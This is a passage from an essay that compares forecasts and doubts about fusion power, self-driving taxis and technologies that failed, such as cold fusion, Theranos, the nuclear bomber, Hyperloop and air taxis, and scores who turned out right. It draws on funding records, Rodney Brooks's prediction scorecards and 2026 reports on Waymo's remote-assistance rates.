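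| Scientist in *Science News* | 1968 | Power by 1998 | No plant yet |
| Post | 1971 | Power by 1990 | No plant yet |
| US planners, Logic III | 1976 | Demonstration reactor in 1998, if Congress paid | Congress didn't pay; no reactor |
| US advisory panel | 1990 | Demonstration plant in 2025, if budgets nearly doubled | Budgets fell; no plant |
| Helion, a US company | 2021 | Net electricity from a prototype as soon as 2024 | Missed; company dropped the goal |

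### Did the money never come?

Enthusiasts answer that governments never paid for the schedule. Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, makes this case in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, a 2002 history. In 1980 Congress passed a law based on the plan, but the government never carried it out. The 1990 panel assumed that the annual budget would grow from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but Congress provided $244 million that year. The planners had meant the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton as an early step, but the United States never built a major successor to it.

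The budget figures support Dean. For 1984, Logic III called for about $650 million and Logic II for about $410 million, both in 1978 dollars. American fusion spending peaked that year at $468.5 million, which was only about $300 million in 1978 dollars because prices had risen by more than half. Since then, according to IFP, spending has stayed below even Logic I, which fusion researchers call "fusion never". At Livermore, officials mothballed a large magnetic machine the day after workers finished it, then cancelled it without running an experiment. The 1976 planners' dates depended on funding that Congress didn't provide, so it isn't fair to count them as failed predictions.

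Lack of money doesn't excuse the earlier forecasts, though. American spending rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, but Spitzer's plasma escaped far faster than his theory predicted. Laser fusion also needed far more energy than expected. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Nuclear Fusion* (2026), Kim Budil, Livermore's director, recalls that the physicist John Nuckolls first estimated that ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took two million.

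Projects that did get their money also ran late. The Princeton reactor started in 1982, a year late, and was designed to reach breakeven. When it set a record for fusion power in 1994, its Q was 0.3. Europe and Japan paid for large tokamaks, but neither machine broke even in the 1980s as hoped. Livermore planned to finish its National Ignition Facility, or NIF, in 2002 for $2.1 billion, but finished it in 2009 for about $4 billion. The international reactor ITER is still under construction in France. Its projected date had slipped from 2016 to 2035 by 2024, and its official cost has risen from $5 billion to $22 billion.

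Earlier funding might also have paid for the wrong machine. The 1976 planners wanted to choose a design for the next big tokamak in 1979. In 1982, West German researchers accidentally discovered a way of running a tokamak, now called H-mode, that holds the plasma much better.

Congress's funding choices depended partly on researchers' results and partly on the price of oil, which fell almost 70 per cent in real terms between 1981 and 1986. Anyone in 1976 predicting whether a fusion plant would be running in 1998 had to estimate the chance of funding as well as the chance of success. More money would probably have brought fusion closer, but the record of the machines that were funded suggests that 1998 would still have been too early.

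Private investors are now partly testing the defence that fusion lacked money. *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) reports that fusion companies have raised $14.2 billion since 2021, including $4.5 billion in the past year. The planners' $15 billion would be roughly $75 billion today, so companies have raised about a fifth of that amount and divided it among dozens of designs. The companies can also draw on fifty more years of physics research.

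### Where fusion stands in 2026

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) dates NIF's first shot with positive gain to 5 December 2022. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, a gain (Q) of about 1.5. *Igniting the future*, from the Polish plasma institute IFPiLM, lists further successes in 2023 and 2024, with yields between 2.4 and 5.2 megajoules.

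*National Ignition Facility Update* (2026), by the facility's director, Gordon Brunton, reports a record fusion yield of 8.6 megajoules from a 2.05-megajoule laser shot in April 2025. That is a gain of 4.2. Debris has damaged the optics, so his team has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. An upgrade due in 2032 should raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules and the yield above 30 megajoules.

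NIF is still far from net electricity. Its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and even the record shot released fusion energy equal to only about 3 per cent of that, before any loss in turning heat into electricity. A laser power plant would need efficient lasers that could fire several times a second. NIF's main purpose is nuclear weapons research, and it was not designed as a power plant.

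No magnetic machine has reached breakeven. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, hopes to reach it with SPARC, a compact tokamak with unusually strong superconducting magnets. Proctor (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, reported its latest funding in July. In August the company's head of content, Shankland (2026), wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months" and work up to breakeven through gradually stronger pulses. Its designers are aiming for a Q above 10, well beyond breakeven. A chief scientist quoted there says outside physicists worried only about whether the company could build the magnets, which is a method doubt. The company tested a large prototype magnet in 2021 and another kind in 2024, and both worked. Shankland is promoting his employer, but those tests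 are more direct evidence against the doubt than any story about the Wright brothers.

Helion, based in Washington state, set more ambitious dates and is now retreating from them. It has a contract to supply Microsoft from a plant called Orion. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported in September that the company had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" that year on its site, without defining the term. A Helion executive said there was "no universe" in which the plant would reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and the company now expects to reach full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

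Helion has also changed the goal for its prototype, Polaris, from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more electricity than it makes. Helion says "net electricity" was poorly defined, though Neuhauser notes that the term is in common use. Two physicists published criticisms of Helion's approach this year. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner argued that the fuel's nuclei probably won't stay much hotter than its electrons, as the design requires. Helion replies that it can recover electricity before the nuclei cool, and more efficiently than older estimates allow.

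### Which doubts have held

Doubts about how soon fusion power would arrive have been right so far. Teller's deserves the most credit because it covered 42 years, although he called it a guess. As with chess, it was easier to doubt only the next decade, and someone who did that every ten years from 1951 would have been right seven times in a row.

In 2022 a laboratory got more energy from fusion fuel than it put in, disproving the claim that this could never be done. Few experts had put the claim so flatly, since hydrogen bombs had shown in the 1950s that fusion could release enormous energy. More often they worried about particular machines. In 2011 Steven Koonin, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, said of the National Ignition Facility that "some science discovery may be required".

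Doubts about particular fusion methods remain unresolved. Robert Hirsch, who had pushed the United States to build big tokamaks in the 1970s, decided by 1985 that the tokamak was probably impractical for a power plant. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is betting that better magnets have made it practical.

Doubts about fusion's commercial value have held up so far, but only because nobody has a plant to test them on. In IFP's account, doubters argue that most fusion plants would be just another way to boil water and turn a turbine, and that the extreme conditions inside would always make them more expensive than simpler plants. Enthusiasts reply that competition among many companies will lower the cost of magnets and other parts. Even if a working plant proved Commonwealth right about the physics, its investors might still have nothing they could sell.

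### As long again

In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Peter Turchi (2022) describes sixty years of listening to promises about fusion. When the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was said to be 10 years away, and when they were 20 years old, it was said to be 20 years away. He concluded that the only time scale in the problem was the time already spent.

His pattern matches a simple rule for somebody who knows nothing except how long a wait has lasted. Such a person has no reason to think that today falls near the start of the whole wait rather than near its end, so any fraction of it is equally likely to have passed. Fusion research has gone on for 75 years since Spitzer began. The chance of a plant in the next 10 years follows in three steps:

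1. If a plant arrives within 10 years, the whole wait will be at most 85 years.
2. In that case, at least 75/85 of it, or about 88 per cent, has already passed.
3. Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 − 75/85 = 10/85, or about 12 per cent.

For a wait that has lasted *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is:

chance = *t* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

When *t* equals *a*, the chance is one half, so the median estimate of the remaining wait always equals the time already passed, which is 75 years for fusion today.

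The rule isn't especially sceptical. In 1955, when the American programme was four years old, it would have given Bhabha's twenty-year forecast a 20/24 chance, or 83 per cent. In 2021, it would have given scientific breakeven a 12.5 per cent chance within ten years, and NIF achieved it the next year. One success at those odds doesn't discredit the rule, just as one success didn't discredit Fermi's 10 per cent estimate.

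The rule also assumes that a plant will come eventually, so a listener who thinks there is one chance in three that it never will should cut the 12 per cent to 8. The rule gives the same answer after 75 years of steady progress as after 75 years of failure. Suppose the listener judges that NIF's results, the private money and a nearly finished SPARC are three times as likely if a plant is less than ten years away than if it isn't. The odds then rise from 10:75 to 30:75, a chance of about 29 per cent. The factor of three is a guess, and someone who gave more weight to Helion's retreat would choose a smaller one.

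Progress is hard to turn into such a number because it depends on what one measures. Enthusiasts compare fusion's gains in temperature, density and confinement time with the growth of computing power. IFP answers that young technologies need to improve much faster than that, noting that fission reactors went from half a watt in 1942 to 10 million watts in 1954. But Dean charts fusion power in laboratories rising 100-million-fold in the twenty years to 1995, also to about 10 million watts. On that measure fusion improved about as dramatically as fission had, but it still didn't lead to a power plant.

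### Always thirty years away

The joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be is an argument from past hype. Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, finds it in a 1990 issue of *Business Week*, where the physicist Robert Park repeated it and added that fusion now seemed to be sixty years away. The joke copies an older one about Brazil as the country of the future.

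The joke simplifies what the enthusiasts said, much as lists of failed predictions simplify what the doubters said. Spitzer's schedule was about ten years and Bhabha's was twenty. The 1976 planners' estimates ranged from 14 years to never, depending on the budget. The joke also leaves out experts such as Strauss and Teller, who never promised fusion soon.

The joke that fusion is always thirty years away also has a selection effect, because people tell it only about technologies that are still late. Turchi remembers the same joke, with the same thirty years, about electric rocket engines. Nobody tells that version any more, because hundreds of spacecraft now use those engines. A collection of such jokes made today would therefore leave out the technologies that eventually worked.

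Even a fair count of the promises would not show that fusion "always will be" decades away. Enthusiasts have promised fusion in every decade, whether or not a plant was close, so a promise has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence either way. Listeners should ignore it rather than treat it as a sign of failure, just as they should ignore a rejection from experts who rejected nine technologies in ten. Measurements, such as NIF's 8.6 megajoules, should not be discounted like promises.

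The argument from past hype also works only if today's promises resemble the old ones. Bhabha spoke before anyone had held a hot plasma for a thousandth of a second, while Commonwealth has decades of tokamak data. Helion's missed dates look more like the old pattern. Turchi gives a reason for the long delay that might still apply. Engineers could build, test and rebuild electric rocket engines quickly, but a useful fusion experiment is so large and expensive that researchers get few attempts. He expects faster progress if companies can make the machines much smaller and cheaper, which his employer is trying to do.

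## Who was right about self-driving cars?

Engineers can test self-driving cars every day, while fusion researchers rarely get to test a machine. Companies still missed almost every deadline they announced for these cars. Doubters did better, though the best-known doubter's forecast may already have proved wrong, depending on what "driverless" means.

### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane expected computers to do well at jobs that people could reduce to rules, and badly at jobs that depended on making sense of many sights and sounds at once. One of their examples was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. They argued that the turn involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce the driver's behaviour.

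In 2004 the evidence favoured the skeptics. Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, recalls helping to test a robot cart at Stanford in 1979 that averaged four metres an hour around an indoor obstacle course. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich steered itself along a freeway for 20 kilometres at 90 kilometres an hour, but freeway driving doesn't involve left turns across traffic. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose robot vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best travelled little more than seven miles.

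Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar desert course. In November 2007 DARPA held its race on the streets of a closed air base, with human drivers among the robots, and six of eleven finalists finished. One qualifying test made the robots turn left across a stream of oncoming cars. Within three years, then, engineers had done what Levy and Murnane found hard to imagine, though at low speed on a closed site. They did it largely with rules that programmers wrote, so the doubt about that method was wrong too, although today's cars learn much of their driving from recorded examples.

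In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee contrasted earlier doubts that computers could handle a left turn in traffic with Google's experimental cars, which had covered 140,000 miles on public roads. They took this as a sign of how fast computers were advancing. Their argument from past doubters was fair for the left turn itself, but each of Google's cars had a person at the wheel, ready to take over. Removing that person took another decade, and carmakers badly underestimated the work.

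### The promises

| Who | When | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | 2013 | Several self-driving models by 2020 | None |
| Audi | 2014 | Driverless cars by 2016 | None |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla in 2018, with regulators' approval by 2021 | Neither |
| Ford | 2016 | A taxi without a steering wheel in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
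| Musk | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not do it |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its company Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022; GM shut it down in 2024 |
| Musk | 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None |

Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, recounts how Musk missed both of his 2015 dates. In October 2024 Musk promised unsupervised driving in Texas and California for the following year. By Rodney Brooks's count, it was the eleventh year in a row that he had promised this for the next year. Tesla did start a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front seat of each car. Musk said that October that the service would grow to 500 vehicles by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, which meant about 60 vehicles.

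The enthusiasts who backed Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, came closest to being right. MishTalk's *Waymo to Offer Paid-Ride Robot-Only Chauffeurs 2018* predicted that people who thought such cars were decades away would soon be proved wrong. Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, but with safety drivers in the cars. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, about two years later than the post predicted.

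Brooks has kept the best count of executives' promises. He took his list from a web page on 27 March 2017 and has checked it every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he reported that 18 of the 20 promises had come due and that companies had met none of them. Whoever compiled the page may have favoured bold promises. But Brooks settled on his list before anyone knew the outcomes, which makes it much better evidence than embarrassing quotations collected in hindsight.

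Whether a prediction failed can depend on its wording, even in a case as clear as this one. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020), Brooks quoted Musk as saying that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks quoted a news report that gave the prediction as a million cars with self-driving *hardware*. Tesla had probably built about that many cars with the equipment it considered sufficient, so Musk could claim success under the second wording, although customers who expected a robotaxi did not get one.

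Skeptics who made only short-term forecasts risked little in these years, like someone who doubts only that fusion will arrive in the next decade. In March 2019, Cringely (2019), in *Self-driving cars won't happen this year*, predicted only that Musk would be wrong about that year, though he expected legal liability to trouble the industry for years. A determined critic could dispute even the one-year forecast, because during 2019 Waymo was carrying a few hundred approved riders in Chandler, near Phoenix, with nobody at the wheel.

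### "No earlier than"

Rodney Brooks took a bigger risk. He is a roboticist who once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dozens of dated predictions about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and spaceflight, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. Brooks (2018) used three labels:

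- NET, "no earlier than", means that the event will not happen before the stated year.
- BY means that it will happen by the stated year.
- NIML, "not in my lifetime", means that it will not happen before 2050.

Brooks also explained how he chose his dates. He expected a long wait for anything that existed only as a prototype or had not yet been shown working in a laboratory. If companies already used a version widely and only needed to improve it, the technology might come fairly soon. He then allowed for slow adoption. For instance, engineers defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, in 1996, and Brooks admitted that his own method would have led him to predict that everyone would be using it by 2010. At the end of 2017 it carried between 2 and 20 per cent of traffic, depending on the type of traffic.

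A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast expresses doubt only about timing, and it is wrong only if the event happens sooner. "No earlier than 2028" comes true if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong". He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can test his calibration. His forecasts could be marked wrong for optimism only when he added a BY date. For example, he forecast that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031, and he now thinks the later date is in grave danger of being missed.

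He based that forecast on a theory that cities would change to accommodate driverless cars, with reserved lanes, zones without human drivers, and marked pick-up points like bus stops. Cities have done almost none of this, and the taxis use ordinary streets. His "no earlier than" dates for reserved lanes therefore count as correct because the lanes he expected haven't appeared at all.

His NET dates were still far more accurate than the executives' promises. In July 2026 he settled several of them early in a post called *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). One was that battery-electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027. Some readers had called him a pessimist in 2018, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent.

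Brooks also forecast that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo had served five cities in 2025 and would double that to ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. About eighteen months before the forecast fell due, he scored it as correct.

Waymo has already grown faster than Brooks calculated. It was in 14 cities by September, nine more than at the start of the year. If it keeps adding cities at that pace, it will have about 32 at the end of 2027. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will pass 50 well before then. Every new city needs cars, depots and permits, so the steady pace is the safer guess and Brooks will probably be right, though he called the matter closed too early.

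The count also depends on whether suburbs such as Chandler count as separate cities. Brooks noted in 2020 that Chandler is the 84th largest city in the United States, while explaining why he didn't consider it a major one. Counting such suburbs separately would give Waymo more than 14 of the 100 biggest cities, but still far fewer than 50.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) both put the total at 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo doesn't publish the size of each fleet, but Bloomberg estimates reprinted in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) come to at least 3,600 cars, with more than 1,200 around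 San Francisco. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that this expansion took place within a week in late October.

California requires operators to report their rides. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the state had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Waymo's cars had 201 collisions there from July to September, including even the slightest contact, or 6.0 per million miles. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures.

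The service has also had conspicuous failures. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but staff couldn't keep up with the requests, and stationary cars blocked junctions. On 4 July 2026, as crowds gathered for fireworks, Waymo's cars contributed to traffic jams that lasted hours across the north of the city. The company had also taken its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and it began gradually returning them at the end of July.

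### One forecast, two verdicts

In 2018 Brooks also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032, even within a restricted area. That was ten years after the earliest date he gave for a simpler service with fixed stops. He noted that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already take passengers between arbitrary locations.

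In his January scorecard, Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo now had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast, eight years ahead of his date. He didn't mark the forecast as wrong, because people were helping the cars remotely. Instead, he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something appears to have happened but companies delivered less than they had promised.

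By July 2026 he had worked out this defence in more detail, counting three groups of people behind each ride. Agents talk to passengers, remote staff tell a car in difficulty to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. He also had the smaller complaint that Waymo sometimes drops him half a block from his house, when a human driver would stop outside.

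Waymo rejects his description of the remote staff. A spokesman told the columnist Hiltzik (2026) that "A human cannot tele-operate a Waymo vehicle". When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a person several possible paths to choose from, but the software does all the driving. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* quotes a company statement that these requests are often multiple-choice questions.

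Critics think Brooks changed the test after losing. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard* (calvinfo, 2026), bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering". sashank_1509 (2025) complained that Brooks could always demand more, because even if Waymo proved that its cars needed help only once in 1,000 miles, he could multiply that rate by all the miles Americans drive and announce billions of interventions.

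Brooks is partly cleared because he set his condition against remote operation before Waymo's San Francisco service appeared. On 1 January 2019, he wrote beside his forecast of a first service that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But that was a year after his original post, whose table doesn't mention remote staff. Read literally, the 2019 condition also rules out only remote driving, which Waymo's staff don't do. Brooks has since stretched it to cover remote advice.

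His own scoring is the strongest evidence against him. For the 50-city forecast in July 2026, he announced that he would relax his definition and accept services with remote help, but he expected to be right under either definition. He did not relax it for the 2032 forecast, where doing so would have made him wrong. The table below applies each definition to every forecast.

| Brooks's forecast in 2018 | No earlier than | If remote help is allowed | If it is not |
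|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops | 2022 | Right: Cruise, San Francisco, 2022 | Right: none yet |
| Extended service in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo, 2026 | Right: none yet |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Probably right | Almost certainly right |
| Arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | 2032 | Wrong by eight years | Right so far |

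(Recent scorecards print 2021 for the first forecast, although Brooks says that he has never changed the text. It makes no difference to the result.)

He gets four out of four on the strict definition and probably three out of four on the looser one. The looser one seems fairer to his forecast, because he compared the service with Uber and Lyft, and a passenger in 2024 would have found much the same service without a driver. The strict definition is closer to the promise he was criticizing, since carmakers had talked about cars that needed no help from anyone.

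Brooks is right that the enthusiasts changed their definition too. "Self-driving car" once meant a family car that would go wherever its owner told it, and now mostly means a taxi that works inside a mapped area. Anyone who cites Waymo as proof that the carmakers' promises came true has changed the definition at least as much as Brooks has. On Hacker News, strange_quark replied to bhelkey that the companies were the ones doing the lawyering, because they leave remote help out of the interventions they report to the state.

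### A number that could settle it

The two sides could have agreed on how rarely a person must intervene for a car to count as self-driving. In the 2025 thread, a reader named tsimionescu suggested that the cars were not really driving themselves if a person had to step in every mile or two, but that Waymo had succeeded and Brooks's forecast was wrong if the cars requested help themselves, and only every 20 or 100 miles or so. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, used a similar test in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, writing that true self-driving was a long way off if companies relied on call centres as often as hourly.

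Nobody outside the companies knew how often their cars needed remote help. Cruise admitted in 2023 that its cars needed it every few miles, and Brooks assumed that Waymo's did too. According to new California figures, Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in 33.3 million miles from July to September 2026. That is about one every 206 miles, or roughly one every ten hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. Because the count measures stops, it may omit some advice given to moving cars, but Waymo passes both tests unless it omits a great deal.

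Brooks's forecast would have been much easier to score if he had written in 2018 that a person would intervene no more than once in 100 miles. David Levy's chess bet was that clear, and Levy didn't judge it himself. Brooks scores his own forecasts, and one reader of the 2026 scorecard pointed out that a prediction market avoids that problem.

On this evidence, doubts about the next few years were right, and the skeptics lost little by holding them. Brooks doubted that a first service would start within four years, and he was right almost to the month, while carmakers had announced 2019 or 2020. He also doubted that a later milestone would come within fourteen years, but it came after about six, if his words are read in their ordinary sense. Forecasts about chess and Go followed a similar pattern, doing well over about a decade and badly over longer periods. The doubt that a car would drive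 anywhere, in any weather, without help has held so far, and no company claims to have built such a car.

It is still unclear whether driverless taxis can make money. Brooks wrote in 2018 that the real test would come when their owners were making money, and General Motors gave up on Cruise after spending about $10 billion. Waymo had annual revenues of about $350 million at the end of 2025, but 47.9 per cent of the miles its cars drove in California last quarter had no passenger aboard. Its cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per thousand miles, the same rate as the quarter before, so Waymo's staff have to help an empty car about as often as one carrying a passenger.

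## Which technologies failed as their doubters expected?

Driverless taxis arrived, but years later than carmakers had promised. Lists of refuted doubters leave out everyone who correctly expected a technology to fail. In the best-known failures, most doubters questioned the technology's cost, its usefulness, or whether its inventor had really done what he announced, and few called it impossible.

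### Claims that somebody had already done it

In March 1989 two electrochemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They ran a current through palladium electrodes in heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. According to Scientific American, they reasoned that the cell gave off far more heat than any chemical reaction could, so the deuterium nuclei must be fusing.

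Physicists had a simple test for cold fusion. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, so one watt of heat from fusion should come with roughly a trillion neutrons a second. That would kill an unshielded person at the bench within an hour or so, but Fleischmann and Pons were in good health. They offered gamma-ray measurements as evidence of fusion, but a group at MIT found serious flaws in them, according to Physics World. In November 1989 an expert panel told the US Department of Energy that it had found no convincing evidence (Energy Research Advisory Board, *Cold Fusion Research*, 1989). Utah ran a cold fusion institute until 1991, but its staff couldn't reproduce the results either.

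The US Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again in 2004, at the request of researchers in the field, and concluded that the claims were no more convincing than they had been fifteen years earlier (Physics Today, *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore*, 2005). Google then spent about $10 million on a larger re-test, according to Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*. The team suspected that scientists had dismissed the idea too early, so it was not trying to prove the doubters right. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette et al., 2019) reports that the team found no evidence of the effect.

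In 2025 the same team published a different experiment, in which they fired deuterium ions at palladium and found that loading the metal with extra deuterium raised the rate of fusion by about 15 per cent. Their machine used vastly more power than the reactions released. Ball considers the team vindicated in their view that hydrogen in palladium deserves study, but nobody has yet confirmed the surplus heat reported in 1989.

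Theranos, a Californian company, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. In January 2015, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies unreliable research, searched the main index of medical papers for the company's name and found two articles by its employees, both unrelated to its technology (Ioannidis, 2015, *Stealth research*). He complained that nobody outside the company could tell whether the tests worked, but he didn't claim that they failed.

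He told The Stanford Daily that Theranos's lawyers tried to get him to recant or soften this, and that he refused. A few months later Eleftherios Diamandis, a clinical biochemist in Toronto, examined the company's claims about speed, cost, pain and the delivery of results. He concluded that the company was breaking no new ground, according to BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research*. That October the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

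However, missing papers alone are a weak sign of failure. Ioannidis later helped examine 47 health start-ups that had each been worth over a billion dollars, and according to figures in Healthcare Dive, 22 of them had no highly cited medical papers. An investor who took that as proof of failure would have rejected nearly half of these companies. Diamandis had the stronger argument because he compared the product with what ordinary laboratories already offered.

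The MIT physicists and the two professors doubted that somebody had already done something, rather than making a forecast. Anyone with access to the apparatus could check, so they didn't have to wait decades for a verdict. Some critics of cold fusion go further. The Oxford physicist Frank Close told Silicon Republic that it should be impossible according to a vast amount of established science, which comes close to an impossibility doubt, though he added that nobody can prove a negative in science.

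### Cost and usefulness

In 1946 American engineers began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that might stay in the air for days. The programme ran for 15 years and cost about $1 billion. When it ended, no aeroplane had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype, according to *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) by GAO, the government's auditor.

The doubters of nuclear-powered aircraft included the officials in charge. The Air Force planned a first flight for 1956, in a modified B-36 bomber, but Defence Secretary Charles E. Wilson abruptly cancelled the flights in 1953. Arnold Air Force Base's *History in Two* describes him as a skeptic about flights meant only to prove the principle. President Kennedy stopped the whole programme in 1961. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that he told Congress the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable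 future was "still very remote", and that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars.

Doubters of nuclear-powered aircraft mainly questioned their value. Engineers had already run a jet engine on a reactor's heat, on the ground in Idaho, and a B-36 had carried a working reactor on 47 flights without drawing power from it. But a reactor needs heavy shielding, and the crew of that B-36 sat in a lead- and rubber-lined cabin that weighed about 12 tons. Meanwhile, the Air Force had acquired long-range missiles and bombers that could refuel in the air. General Electric, which built the reactors, conceded the doubters' point when it protested afterwards that the programme had ended mainly because the military had no requirement for such an aircraft.

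Wilson and Kennedy also controlled the funding, so they helped make their own forecast come true. Fusion researchers make the same complaint about Congress. Lack of funding is a weaker excuse for this programme because its engineers had spent a billion dollars without producing a prototype, though the auditors also blamed frequent changes in the programme's aims.

In 2013 Elon Musk proposed Hyperloop, a system that would carry passenger capsules from Los Angeles to San Francisco in about 35 minutes through a tube with most of the air pumped out. He estimated the cost at under $6 billion, or roughly $17 million a mile. Critics mostly accepted the physics but disputed the price. Fortune (2022) reports that estimates leaked in 2016 from Hyperloop One, the best-funded company trying to build such a line, were $84 million to $121 million a mile, five to seven times Musk's figure.

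In November 2020 the company, by then called Virgin Hyperloop, sent two of its executives on a 15-second ride along 500 metres of test tube in the Nevada desert. They reached 100 miles an hour, slower than many ordinary trains. The company laid off staff and turned to freight in 2022, and in December 2023 *Once buzzy startup Hyperloop One to shutter* (McBride, 2023) reported that it was closing. Other companies are still trying, among them Hardt Hyperloop in the Netherlands, but nobody sells tickets for a hyperloop. Doubts about the hyperloop's value have held up for thirteen years, though that is a short time for a new kind of railway.

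### Flying cars and air taxis

The American engineer Moulton Taylor built a working flying car, the Aerocar, which towed its own wings as a trailer on the road. US authorities certified it in 1956. A manufacturer agreed to mass-produce it if he could find 500 buyers, and he found about half that number. Flying cars were possible by then, but a doubter who expected few people to want one would have been right for the seventy years since.

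Companies have since changed the product, much as carmakers did with the self-driving car. They now promise air taxis, electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry a few passengers across a city, with a professional pilot or no pilot. Uber's air taxi division expected to start a service in 2023, and Joby Aviation, which bought the division, aimed for 2024. Manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), from the aviation news service AIN, reports that nobody bought a ticket in 2026 either, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had yet to certify any such aircraft.

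Air taxis can now fly, but their commercial service is still delayed. In November, Archer and Beta received limited FAA certificates that allow them to carry passengers, and Beta began doing so in upstate New York and Vermont, according to Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026). The certificates don't allow them to charge fares. The same month, AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reported that Joby and Archer had delayed their expected start again, to 2027.

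China is further ahead. Yan (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, reports that the company EHang has flown passengers more than 5,000 times in Hefei in aircraft with no pilot. EHang holds every certificate it needs for the aircraft and for running flights. But in August it still lacked permission to sell tickets to the public, according to Wu (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. Regulators had grown cautious after a light aircraft with a human pilot crashed in June, and EHang withdrew its forecast of 600 million yuan in revenue for the year. Its chief executive insisted that neither demand nor the technology was at fault.

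The doubts about timing have all been right, but the doubt about value remains untested because nobody has yet had to pay. In his dated list of predictions, Rodney Brooks gave 2036 as the earliest year any American with enough money could buy a flying car. His forecast covers only privately owned cars, so air taxis could become common without proving it wrong.

### A verdict that changed

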